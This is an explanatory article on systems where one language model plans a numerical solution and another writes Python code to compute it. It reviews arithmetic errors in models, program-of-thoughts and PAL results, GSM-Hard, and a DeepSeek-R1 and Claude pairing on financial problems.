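# Separating reasoning from computation: one language model plans, another writes the code that calculates

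## Why language models get numbers wrong and what a second model is meant to fix

Separating reasoning from computation is a way of building systems with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that one part works out how to solve a numerical problem and another does the arithmetic. In the two-model form, one language model reads the problem and writes out the steps of a solution. A second model turns those steps into a short computer program, and ordinary software runs the program to produce the answer. The system ignores any figures the first model calculated along the way.

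The design responds to a common complaint that a model can pick the right formula and still write down the wrong number. In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) treats arithmetic as the weakest part of mathematical reasoning, since one wrong intermediate result spoils an otherwise flawless chain of deduction. Zhang (2025) reports in *Comprehension Without Competence* that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both correctly explained how to compare two decimals, but both said 9.11 was larger than 9.9.

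Handing the arithmetic to a program seems an obvious way to fix calculation errors, and it takes only one model. In program of thoughts, an older method, a single model writes its solution as a program and an interpreter runs it. Adding a second model therefore has to improve on that method. The possible gain also depends on how badly current models calculate, which has changed a good deal since 2025.

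### How a model writes a number

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. It generates numbers the same way it generates sentences, from left to right.

When numbers are added, carries move from right to left, opposite to the order in which a language model writes digits. For example, 3,456 + 6,543 is 9,999, while 3,456 + 6,544 is 10,000, so a change of one in the last digit changes every digit of the answer. A model that answers directly has to output the first digit before it has written out any of the columns that digit depends on.

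In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and four other Google researchers (2026) gave leading models 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without code, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Most of the errors took one of two forms. In a "close carry" error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries a one anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways by a few places. These two forms account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

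Some of the misalignment seems to come from the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces for the model. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a seven-digit number becomes two groups of three and a single digit. Bie and colleagues found GPT-5 more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

Multiplication is harder than addition. Long addition needs about one small step per digit, but long multiplication needs a partial product for every pair of digits, so the work grows with the square of the length. The carries can also be larger. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out that the tens column of 99 × 99 carries 17 to the next column, whereas adding two numbers never carries more than 1. They ran 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four on small open models, and accuracy dropped as the number of carries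 rose.

A bigger problem for anyone who relies on these answers is that the wrong ones look right. For Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, the average error was 1.1% of the true value. Larger models make similar errors. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested every product in order of size, with instructions to answer with only the integer. GPT-5.2 got everything up to 126 × 126 right, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82. The correct product is 10,414, which is close enough that a reader checking for plausibility would miss the error.

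Unlike a language model, an interpreter, usually the one for the programming language Python, carries out each instruction in a program by fixed rules, using the processor's arithmetic circuits to calculate. The same program with the same input gives the same result every time, and calculations with longer whole numbers take slightly more time but lose no accuracy. Most languages round decimal fractions to about 15 to 17 significant digits, but the rounding follows published rules, so a programmer can plan for it. The interpreter does not check whether the formula suits the question.

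### What current models can calculate without tools

Most of the poor results above come from models that had to answer at once. Models can also write out intermediate work first, which is called chain of thought, and many recent models do so at great length. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. They used 500 problems per operation, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and counted an answer as correct only if the first 15 digits all matched. The table gives their results for GPT-5 at its minimum and maximum reasoning settings.

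| Operation | Correct, minimal reasoning | Correct, maximal reasoning | Tokens per problem, minimal | Tokens per problem, maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 21 | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 21 | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 22 | 16,165 |
| Powers and roots | 2.4% | 46.8% | 21 | 28,086 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 21 | 19,709 |

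The researchers forbade calculators but could not see inside the commercial systems, so they treat these figures as upper bounds. Even so, a score of 97.8% on long multiplication is hard to reconcile with Zhang's larger claim that the architecture of these models makes reliable execution impossible. The model with that score used nearly 9,000 tokens per multiplication, while a line of code that requests the same product takes a few dozen. Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more, almost 12,000 tokens per multiplication, but got only 42.2% right.

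Accuracy by number of digits varies a lot with the models and the date. In *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026), frontier models stayed above 50% up to 8-digit multiplication, smaller models' accuracy collapsed at 4 digits, and all of them failed at 15. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) instead measures problems by the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, and reports accuracy close to zero in many cases once that product passes 100.

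The newest figures are much better. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gives models seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to a pair of nine-digit numbers, five times each. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 scored 35 out of 35. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but that comparison is flawed because the expected answer in the 2025 run was itself wrong, having been rounded by JavaScript. The sample is also small. Even if every trial were independent, a model that errs 8% of the time would get all 35 right in about one run in twenty.

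Real problems usually involve a string of operations easier than nine-digit products, so accuracy over many steps matters at least as much as accuracy on a single hard one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this kind of accuracy in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns common words whole numbers between −99 and 99, followed by a list of words. The model had to return the sum of the listed words' numbers. Because the list supplies the plan, a model can fail only in execution. They measured the longest list that each model could sum in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written intermediate work, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six.

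If every step is equally likely to fail, 80% over 2,176 steps means a success rate of about 0.9999 per step for GPT-5, and 80% over 120 steps means about 0.998 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are good, but the steps are only additions of small integers.

Accuracy also falls as the number of steps grows on two other benchmarks. Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *L0-Reasoning Bench*, had 20 models trace very simple Python programs line by line, using only addition, subtraction and tests of equality. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, got more than 95% of the traces fully right when they averaged 13 steps and 82% when they averaged 246. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, replaced numbers with a symbol-rewriting game of up to 30 steps, and accuracy also fell with the step count in both commercial and open models.

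So language models can now do some arithmetic. Small models still cannot, nor can models that answer without written work, and as of GPT-5, language models cannot calculate roots and standard deviations to full precision. But a strong model with room to write is probably close to reliable on the three- to six-digit figures of an ordinary business problem. The argument for ignoring such a model's figures is then less about accuracy and more that a program costs less to run and is easier to check than nine thousand tokens of long multiplication.

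### One problem through two models

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built around generated code, describes a division of labour in which the model proposes a procedure and the surrounding software executes it. A two-model system also divides the proposal step, with one model planning the procedure and the other writing it as code.

A company had revenue of $48.6 million in 2023. Revenue grew by 7.5% in 2024 and by 12% in 2025, and costs in 2025 came to 83% of that year's revenue. What was the profit in 2025?

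The *reasoner* is the model that reads this question and writes the solution steps. Its output is the *reasoning path*, an ordered list in ordinary language:

1. Increase the 2023 revenue by 7.5% to get the 2024 revenue.
2. Increase the 2024 revenue by 12% to get the 2025 revenue.
3. Subtract costs, which are 83% of the 2025 revenue.

A reasoner will usually do the sums as well. Suppose it writes 58.4144 for the revenue of 2025, where the right figure is 58.5144. The *code model* takes the path, with the data from the question, and writes a program:

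```python
revenue_2023 = 48.6
revenue_2024 = revenue_2023 * (1 + 0.075)
revenue_2025 = revenue_2024 * (1 + 0.12)
profit_2025 = revenue_2025 * (1 - 0.83)
print(round(profit_2025, 2))
```

The interpreter runs the program and prints 9.95, so the profit is $9.95 million. The reasoner's own figure would have led to 9.93, but that figure doesn't affect the result because the program recomputes everything from the numbers in the question.

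That slip is a *calculation error*, a wrong number from a right method. A *plan error* is a misread problem, a wrong formula or a missing step in the reasoning path. If the reasoner had added the two growth rates to get 19.5%, the program would have run without error and printed 9.87. A *translation error* is a program that does not do what the reasoning path says. If the code model applies the 12% to the revenue of 2023 by mistake, the output is 9.25, which, like the other wrong answers, does not look absurd. Executing a program prevents calculation errors but not plan errors, and it makes translation errors possible, which cannot occur when a model reasons in text alone.

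It is sensible to take the program's printed output directly as the answer, because a model can make mistakes when retyping it. One of the models Bie and colleagues tested was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It did far better than the others on long additions, but it still made mistakes, some because it did not use the tool and some because it miscopied the tool's result.

Discarding the reasoner's figures can come too late when the plan depends on an intermediate value, because a calculation error can then turn into a plan error. Suppose a special levy applies to profits above $9.94 million. If the reasoner miscalculates the profit as $9.93 million, it will leave the levy out of the path, and a program that follows the path will leave it out too. To prevent this, the path has to state the condition ("if the profit exceeds 9.94, subtract the levy") so that the program checks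 it.

### When the program wins

A simple calculation compares the chance of success when a model does arithmetic in text with the chance when it runs code. Let *p* be the chance that the plan is right, *n* the number of arithmetic operations in it, and *q* the chance that the model gets any one operation right in text. Assume that these events are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. Text reasoning then succeeds with probability *p*·*q*ⁿ. Let *t* be the chance that the code model produces a working program that follows the plan. The interpreter adds practically no error, so the chance of success with execution is *p*·*t*.

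If *p* = 0.9, *n* = 10, *t* = 0.97 and *q* = 0.99, text reasoning succeeds 81% of the time and code succeeds 87% of the time. If *q* rises to 0.999, text reasoning succeeds 89% of the time, while code stays at 87%. The table also includes a longer problem and a better calculator.

| Chance of getting one operation right (*q*) | Text, 10 operations | Text, 50 operations | Code, either length |
|---|---|---|---|
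| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Both formulas include *p*, so it cancels out of the comparison. Code is more accurate when *t* is greater than *q*ⁿ. For ten operations and *t* = 0.97, that means when *q* is below about 0.997. GPT-5's implied *q* on additions of small integers is 0.9999, so calculating in text would remain more accurate for up to about 300 operations. On long multiplications with minimal reasoning, its *q* is 0.14, so code is more accurate even for a single operation. The June 2026 result of 35 out of 35 doesn't show which method is better for a model, because the sample is too small to distinguish a *q* of 0.99 from 0.999.

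The formula doesn't require independence. It needs only the chance that each step succeeds given that all the steps before it were correct, a standard fact about such products that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* So *q* may depend on what came before. But anyone who measures *q* on isolated sums and *p* on word problems, then multiplies the two, is assuming independence, and problems that are hard to plan may well contain harder arithmetic too.

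The assumption that *q* is constant is more doubtful. Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier turns and found that its accuracy on later turns fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models showed the effect too, but Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer did not. This doesn't affect the formula above, which counts an attempt as failed after the first error, but it does affect whether a model is likely to notice an error and recover. Models sometimes do recover, so *p*·*q*ⁿ underestimates their accuracy when they calculate in text.

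The assumption that *t* is constant is also doubtful, because a path with fifty operations needs a longer program, which has more places for a wrong variable or a lost minus sign. If the model translates each operation faithfully with probability *r*, then *t* is roughly *r*ⁿ for *n* operations, and the comparison depends on whether a model is better at writing an operation as code than at carrying it out. It plainly is for long multiplication that takes 8,749 tokens, but this is less obvious for 48.6 × 1.075.

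These formulas don't depend on how many models are involved, so experiments have to separate the effect of running code from the effect of adding a second model. Researchers can measure the effect of running code by comparing a model's answers in text with the output of programs that the same model writes. To measure what a second model adds, they have to compare one model that both plans and writes the program with a pair that shares the work. A second model can help by raising *t*, if it writes better code than the reasoner does, or by raising *p*, if the reasoner plans better when it does not have to write code. Comparing a finished pair, such as DeepSeek-R1 and a code model on financial problems, with a model that reasons in text alone would mix the two effects in a single number.

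## One model writes the program and an interpreter runs it

Researchers first measured the effect of running code with a single model. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) introduced program-aided language models in November of that year, and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced program of thoughts shortly afterwards. The two methods are nearly the same, and both use Python.

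Google had already tried Python programs on the same kind of word problem with PaLM, its model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored lower than it did with chain of thought. Both new papers mainly used Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on computer code.

Chen and colleagues objected to having language models calculate in text for three reasons: the models make arithmetic errors, especially with large numbers; they cannot solve polynomial or differential equations; and they are inefficient at carrying out repeated operations. The paper illustrates the third with an example in which each addition is right 90% of the time, so fifty in a row are all right less than 1% of the time. This is *q*ⁿ from the previous section, with *q* = 0.9 and *n* = 50.

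### From question to program

Both groups used few-shot prompting instead of training a model. They put a few solved examples before the new question, and the model continued the pattern. Each example in a chain-of-thought prompt has a question, a solution in sentences and a final answer. The new prompts replace the sentences with a program and omit the answer, because the interpreter computes it.

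Gao and colleagues kept the questions from earlier chain-of-thought prompts, where these existed, and rewrote only the solutions so that better-chosen examples could not account for a gain. Chen and colleagues wrote 10 to 20 examples for each dataset and kept the four to eight that did best on a small validation set. This selection may be why their method scores almost 6 points higher than PAL on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, when the two methods are within half a point of each other on grade-school problems. The examples don't have to run. Two of the nine that Chen and colleagues print for grade-school problems use an undefined variable, which would stop Python with an error.

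Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The question is how many loaves are left. Working in text, the model adds the sales to get 132, writes 200 − 132 − 6 and answers 62. As a program, the solution looks roughly like this:

```python
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
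sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
loaves_left = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
print(loaves_left)
```

The interpreter prints 74, which is correct. This is an odd example for a method about calculation, though, because the arithmetic behind the wrong answer, 200 − 132 − 6 = 62, is correct. The model made a planning error by subtracting the returned loaves instead of adding them. Writing a program happened to produce the right plan, and the interpreter had no arithmetic error to correct.

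The paper's appendix includes a true calculation error, in a problem where a bag marked at $3,921,772.0722 has a 5% discount. The model correctly decides to take 95% of the price, but it writes 3,730,654.0682 instead of 3,725,683.4686.

Variable names such as `sold_morning` don't affect how the interpreter runs the program, but they help the model by tying each number to something in the question. When Gao and colleagues replaced the names with single letters, accuracy on math problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain of thought. Adding comments that explained each letter raised it to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall, from 71.6% to 60.2%. Accuracy fell further, to 45.8%, when they asked for the whole calculation as one equation. So programs help partly because they spell out the steps one at a time, as a chain of thought does.

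Both groups ran each finished program once and took the output as the answer. Gao and colleagues mention that one could also run the program piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, as tool-integrated reasoning does, but they ran it once for simplicity. Chen and colleagues let programs call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations, so the model only had to set up the equation. Because generated code could delete files, they allowed only a fixed set of modules.

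Some questions need another step after the program runs. In one multiple-choice question, two trains set off at 11 am and the program calculates that they meet after 2.05 hours, but the options are times of day. Chen and colleagues put the output into a new prompt and let the model finish in text, so the model again does a little arithmetic without an interpreter.

They also tried prompts with an instruction and no examples. The model then tended to write its reasoning in comments, which Python ignores, so they lowered the probability of the # sign that opens a comment.

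The last step, voting (also called self-consistency), is optional. The model writes 40 programs for one question, choosing tokens with some randomness. The interpreter runs them all, and the most common output becomes the answer.

Here one model both plans and writes the code, so a gain over chain of thought is evidence that running the code helps, or perhaps that writing in code does, but not that a second model would. Gao and colleagues favour the first explanation, because accuracy collapsed when the model had to work out its program's output itself.

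### Program of thoughts on eight datasets

Chen and colleagues used five sets of math word problems and three sets of financial questions. The table shows Codex's accuracy in percent on seven of the eight sets, and the gain in percentage points. The last column shows the gain when both methods use voting over 40 samples.

| Dataset | Contents | Chain of thought | Program of thoughts | Gain | Gain with voting |
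|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 63.1 | 71.6 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 45.3 | 54.1 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| SVAMP | Short word problems | 76.4 | 85.2 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| TabMWP | Word problems with a table | 65.2 | 73.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| FinQA | Financial tables and text | 40.4 | 64.5 | 24.1 | 23.7 |
| ConvFinQA | Financial questions in a conversation | 45.6 | 64.6 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
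| TAT-QA | Financial tables and text | 61.4 | 69.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |

The average gain without voting is about 12 points, the figure in the paper's abstract, but no single dataset's gain is close to that. The gains on the four math datasets are all between 8 and 9 points, and the average is higher only because of larger gains on FinQA and ConvFinQA.

MultiArith, the fifth math set, appears only in the test without examples. Program of thoughts scored 92.2% on it, compared with 79.3% for chain of thought, and the average gain over all five sets in that test was again about 12 points. But the chain-of-thought scores in that test are GPT-3 results from an earlier paper, while Chen and colleagues mainly used Codex, so some of the gap may be due to the difference between models.

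Chen and colleagues attributed the large gains on FinQA and ConvFinQA to figures in the millions, which Codex often miscalculated. They graded chain of thought leniently on FinQA, accepting answers within 0.1% of the right one, so strict grading would probably widen the gap. The gain was much smaller on TAT-QA, which has similar material, perhaps partly because some of its answers are text.

Voting removes most of the advantage on GSM8K and SVAMP but almost none of it on finance. In PAL's tests on GSM8K, the gain similarly shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.4. This is probably because errors with small numbers vary between samples, so voting filters them out, but voting can't correct a seven-digit product if the model gets it wrong nearly every time.

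Another baseline keeps the chain of thought but uses a calculator to correct its equations. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4% and made no difference on AQuA. Chen and colleagues say it helped so little because the procedure is too rigid to catch many of the calculations. If it did catch most of them, though, roughly three quarters of the gain from writing programs on GSM8K would have to come from something other than correct arithmetic, such as better plans like those in the bakery problem.

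Their breakdown of AQuA by question type fits that interpretation. The two methods did about equally well on plain arithmetic questions. Programs helped most with equations, repeated operations, symbolic problems and combinatorics, where a loop or a call to SymPy can replace a long derivation.

Chen and colleagues later also tested GPT-4, a much stronger model. Program of thoughts raised GPT-4's score from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 97.0% to 97.4% on SVAMP. The gain on FinQA was still almost 16 points, from 58.2% to 74.0%.

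### PAL on GSM8K

GSM8K, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, became the standard test for this kind of work. Gao and colleagues report that PAL solved 72.0% of its 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs, compared with 65.6% for Codex with chain of thought and 19.7% for Codex answering directly. They stress PAL's 15-point lead over PaLM with chain of thought, but the programs account for only 6.4 points of it, because Codex was already almost 9 points ahead of PaLM when both reasoned in text.

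The gain depended on how well the model could code. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model for general text, PAL scored 8.6% and chain of thought 26.5%. With its successor, text-davinci-002, PAL led 65.8% to 46.9%. For the weaker model, *t* was evidently so low that writing programs lost more accuracy than the interpreter could restore. This indirectly supports using a second model, since a system could keep a reasoner that codes badly and have another model write the code. The dependence on coding ability may also explain why the PaLM team's attempt failed.

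An appendix to *PAL* comes close to separating the plan from the code. It builds on least-to-most prompting, in which a model splits a question into simpler ones and answers them in order. Gao and colleagues kept the splitting step in ordinary language but had the model answer in Python. On 500 GSM8K problems, this method scored 72.8%, compared with 67.2% when the model also answered in text. But PAL without the splitting step scored 72.0% on the full set, so planning in words first seems to have added little when the same model did both parts.

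The method also helped on tasks with hardly any arithmetic. On questions about how many vegetables or musical instruments a list contained, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 96.7%.

### GSM-Hard and the effect of large numbers

About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so the benchmark is a weak test of hard arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore made GSM-Hard, which replaces one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. The wording stays the same and the right plan should too, so if accuracy falls, calculation errors are the most likely cause.

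| Codex's method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| PAL | 72.0% | 61.2% |

PAL's lead grows from 6 points to 38. The paper's text gives slightly different scores on GSM-Hard, 20.1% for chain of thought and 61.5% for PAL. Putting large numbers in the example questions raised chain of thought's score by only half a point.

To check that arithmetic was to blame, Gao and colleagues compared the model's written solutions to the original and large-number versions of 25 questions. They judged the reasoning nearly identical in 16 cases and concluded that calculation was the main problem. The sample is small and the judging looks generous. In one pair they marked as identical, the question asks for the price of contact lenses. The model's solution to the original version leaves out a 10% discount and counts two boxes, while its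 solution to the large-number version includes the discount and counts one box.

PAL's own scores also suggest that GSM-Hard tests more than arithmetic. Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits, so PAL should have stayed at 72% if only the arithmetic had become harder, but its score fell by almost 11 points. Some of the questions no longer make sense with the larger numbers. One describes a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, 9,318,738 of them red, and asks how many are yellow. The answer is about minus 46.6 million. In the 2023 conference version of *PAL*, Gao and colleagues assume that such problems lower every method's accuracy by 5 to 10%, though they did not have the resources to check them all.

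The answer key may also be biased towards PAL. For the 71% of questions that PAL had solved in the original version, Gao and colleagues put the new number into PAL's program and recorded the output as the correct answer. For most of the rest, they sampled more programs until one gave the right original answer, and they worked out the last 50 by hand. A program can reach the right original answer by a wrong method, and the key is then wrong in PAL's favour. They checked 25 programs and found all of them correct, which makes a large bias unlikely but does not rule out one of a few percent.

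Another flaw has the opposite effect. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that the substitution had left 298 GSM-Hard problems unchanged, more than a fifth of the set. If Codex did as well on those as on GSM8K generally, its accuracy in text on the changed problems was closer to 11% than 23%, and PAL's was about 58%. The gap would then be wider than the published one.

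Large numbers can also cause errors in the plan. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) took 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 variants of each at six sizes of number. When a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4o translated its solution into Python without repairing the logic, and an interpreter ran the program. If the program gave the right answer, they counted the mistake as a calculation error or a miscopied number; otherwise, they counted it as a logical error. This method also pairs a reasoning model with a code-writing model, but uses them to measure errors. It classified 197 of 200 hand-checked responses correctly.

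When numbers grew from their original size to between one and ten million, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of calculation and copying errors rose from 0.5% to 38.6%, and its rate of logical errors rose from 13.5% to 17.3%. For Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the rate of logical errors rose by 14 percentage points. Of the nine models in the main test, only GPT-4o showed almost no change in its rate of logical errors. So arithmetic errors probably account for most of the 38-point gap on GSM-Hard, and worse plans may account for some of the accuracy that PAL lost.

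### The errors that stayed

Chen and colleagues went through 198 numerical questions from TAT-QA on which program of thoughts was marked wrong. The program took the wrong value from the table or text in 47% of them, used the wrong logic in 33%, and did both in 15%. The remaining 5% turned out to be correct answers, and the researchers listed no calculation errors.

A model that picks the wrong value has usually misread the problem, which is a plan error. Wrong logic could be a plan error or a translation error. When a single model writes the program directly, there is no reasoning path to compare the program with, so nobody can tell which error caused the wrong logic.

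Gao and colleagues report that all of PAL's generated code was valid Python and that fewer than 1% of the examples stopped with a runtime error, most often because of an undefined variable. PAL still got 28% of GSM8K problems wrong, so nearly all of those wrong answers must have come from programs that ran normally. A system that checks only for crashes would have missed them.

### Codex and today's models

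Codex was a poor calculator by current standards. Yang and colleagues tested seven current small or open models on GSM-Hard without tools, and the models scored between 69.1% and 76.9%, averaging 72.3%. Those scores are higher than Codex's even with an interpreter, although the comparison is rough because Yang's team first filtered the set down to 871 problems. By early 2025, stronger models had mostly stopped making calculation and copying errors. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, GPT-4o made such errors on 5.2% of the problems with the largest numbers, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made none on 100 of those problems.

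When the numbers are of ordinary size, the wording of the prompt can matter as much as the interpreter. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) rechecked GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions. Eight of 20 open models were significantly less accurate on the new versions. For five of those eight, the loss was no longer significant when the model wrote a Python function, but the same was true when it followed reworded examples in plain text.

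GPT-4 had already reached 97.2% on GSM8K by writing programs, which leaves little room to show a difference. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that wrong labels are common in popular benchmarks, so a difference of a point or two near the top may come from errors in the answer key. The gains of 2022 are good evidence that an interpreter helps a model that calculates badly, but a strong model would probably gain far less on grade-school problems. The benefit is less settled for financial questions, where even GPT-4 gained almost 16 points. Researchers in 2025 also used financial questions to compare program of thoughts with a pair of models.

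## DeepSeek-R1 as reasoner and a code model as programmer on financial problems

In 2022 tests, running code helped most on financial questions. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) tested a pair of models on such questions. The reasoner was DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which reasons at length in text before it answers. The code model was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic or GPT-4o from OpenAI. On the 238 hardest problems, R1 got 83.2% right when it worked only in text and 87.8% when paired with Claude. Part of that gain comes from running code, because R1 also improved when it wrote its own programs.

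### The benchmark

FinanceReasoning has 2,238 problems: 1,000 Easy, 1,000 Medium and 238 Hard. Four older collections supplied 1,330 of them, and the other 908 are new. (An appendix puts the older problems at 1,420, but the four collections add up to 1,330, and only that figure fits the total.)

Tang and colleagues changed 208 of the older problems because the recorded answer was wrong or the question was unclear. One question asked for the share of lease payments due in 2018, but its table had no data for that year. The corrections raised R1's score on FinanceMath, one of the older collections, from 71.0% to 83.5%, even though the grading had become stricter.

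To make the new problems, the researchers had GPT-4o extract Python functions from articles on Investopedia, an online financial encyclopedia. After expert review, the library contained 3,133 functions. GPT-4o then wrote questions based on some of them, and eight graduate students and two Chartered Financial Analysts checked the questions and answers.

The researchers graded each problem's difficulty from its reference program, adding the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operators to the logarithm of the combined number of lines and pairs of parentheses. Hard programs average about ten operators, and Easy ones fewer than two. The score doesn't measure how obscure the formula is, so the Hard set should suit methods that run code.

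An answer counts as right if it is within 0.2% of the reference answer and has the requested unit, sign and percentage format. This is stricter than the grading in BizBench, the source of three of the older collections, which allowed a 1% margin, and in FinanceMath, which ignored units and signs. GPT-4o-mini picks out the final number when a model answers in text, and if the model writes a program, the program's output is the answer.

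### A hedge fund's fees, step by step

Tang and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with a problem about a hedge fund that starts the year with $120 million and earns 35%. Its managers charge a management fee of 2% of year-end assets. They also charge an incentive fee of 20% of any profit, net of the management fee, above a "hurdle" of 5% of the initial investment. The task is to calculate the investor's net return in millions of dollars.

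| Step | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end assets | 120 × 1.35 | 162.00 |
| Management fee | 2% of 162 | 3.24 |
| Assets after that fee | 162 − 3.24 | 158.76 |
| Profit after that fee | 158.76 − 120 | 38.76 |
| Hurdle | 5% of 120 | 6.00 |
| Profit above the hurdle | 38.76 − 6 | 32.76 |
| Incentive fee | 20% of 32.76 | 6.552 |
| Net return | 38.76 − 6.552 | 32.208 |

The answer is $32.21 million. No single step is hard, but almost every later line depends on the year-end assets. If *A* is the year-end assets in millions of dollars, the calculation reduces to 0.784*A* − 94.8. A model that writes 161 instead of 162 gets 31.42. This error is 0.6% of the assets but 2.4% of the answer, because subtracting the original $120 million leaves the error in a much smaller number. To stay within the 0.2% margin, the model must calculate the year-end assets to within about $82,000, or one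 part in 2,000.

Moderate rounding is less dangerous here. A model that rounds both fees to the nearest $100,000 gets 32.2, which passes, but rounding them to the nearest million gives 32.0, which fails.

An interpreter would prevent all of these slips, but not a misreading of the fee rules. For example, charging the management fee on the opening $120 million gives 32.88, and charging the incentive fee on the profit without subtracting the hurdle gives 31.01.

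### From R1's reasoning to Claude's program

The two-model procedure has four steps:

1. R1 reads the problem and reasons through it to a solution.
2. The system disregards the numerical results in R1's solution.
3. The code model writes a Python program, "strictly following the reasoning path provided by the Reasoner".
4. An interpreter runs the program, and its output is the answer.

Tang and colleagues do not print the prompts for either role, so it is unclear whether they removed R1's figures before passing the solution to the code model or told the code model to ignore them. A code model given a wrong figure might copy it into the program as a constant.

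In one example in the appendix, R1 had to work out how much of a $250,000, 30-year mortgage at 3.75% the first 12 payments would repay. It chose a correct formula for the balance that remains after 12 payments but calculated $245,366.50 instead of $245,403.05. It then subtracted the balance from $250,000 and answered $4,634, when the right answer is $4,597. The 0.015% error in the balance became a 0.8% error in the answer, four times the permitted margin. R1 also added up the repayments month by month and still gave the wrong answer.

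Claude's program starts from the loan amount and interest rate in the question, recalculates the balance and prints 4597. Claude introduced it as a program "using the formula method", which suggests that it chose between R1's two methods. If so, even a code model told to follow the path strictly makes some decisions about the plan.

Tang and colleagues disregard R1's numbers mainly because they are imprecise. In a sample of R1's failures, they attributed 37.5% to 45% to calculation, depending on problem difficulty, and concluded that models need an outside tool or a partner to calculate. They also noticed that models have different strengths. R1 scored higher than OpenAI's o1 when both reasoned in text (83.2% to 81.1%) but lower when both wrote programs (85.3% to 89.1%). Pairing R1 with a better programmer keeps R1 for the reasoning, which it does well.

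They also justify the setup by saying that it isolates R1's financial reasoning. If R1's arithmetic no longer affects the answer, the score should reflect its plans. This is only partly true, because the code model, Claude, also understands finance. It solves most of the Hard problems by itself, so it could silently repair a faulty plan or spoil a good one.

### Six more problems

The table converts the scores on the Hard set into numbers of problems.

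| System | Score | Problems solved, of 238 |
|---|---|---|
| o1, text | 81.1% | 193 |
| R1, text | 83.2% | 198 |
| GPT-4o, own program | 83.6% | 199 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own program | 83.6% | 199 |
| R1, own program | 85.3% | 203 |
| R1 plans, Claude writes the program | 87.8% | 209 |
| o1, own program | 89.1% | 212 |

The abstract compares 83.2% with 87.8%, a gain of 11 problems. R1 gained five of those by writing its own programs, so adding Claude gained the other six. The pair solved ten more problems than Claude did without R1, which is good evidence that R1's reasoning helped Claude.

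The reason the pair did better than R1 with its own programs is less clear, because two things changed at once. Claude wrote the code, and R1 could reason without having to produce a program. A test could separate these effects by having R1 write the path and then translate it into code separately, but Tang and colleagues report no such test.

The paper's text gives a score only for the pair with Claude. It reports that both pairs did significantly better than the individual models, and that Claude followed R1's logic better than GPT-4o did, "without introducing noise". GPT-4o and Claude scored the same when working alone, so skill at solving a problem with code may not predict skill at translating another model's plan into code.

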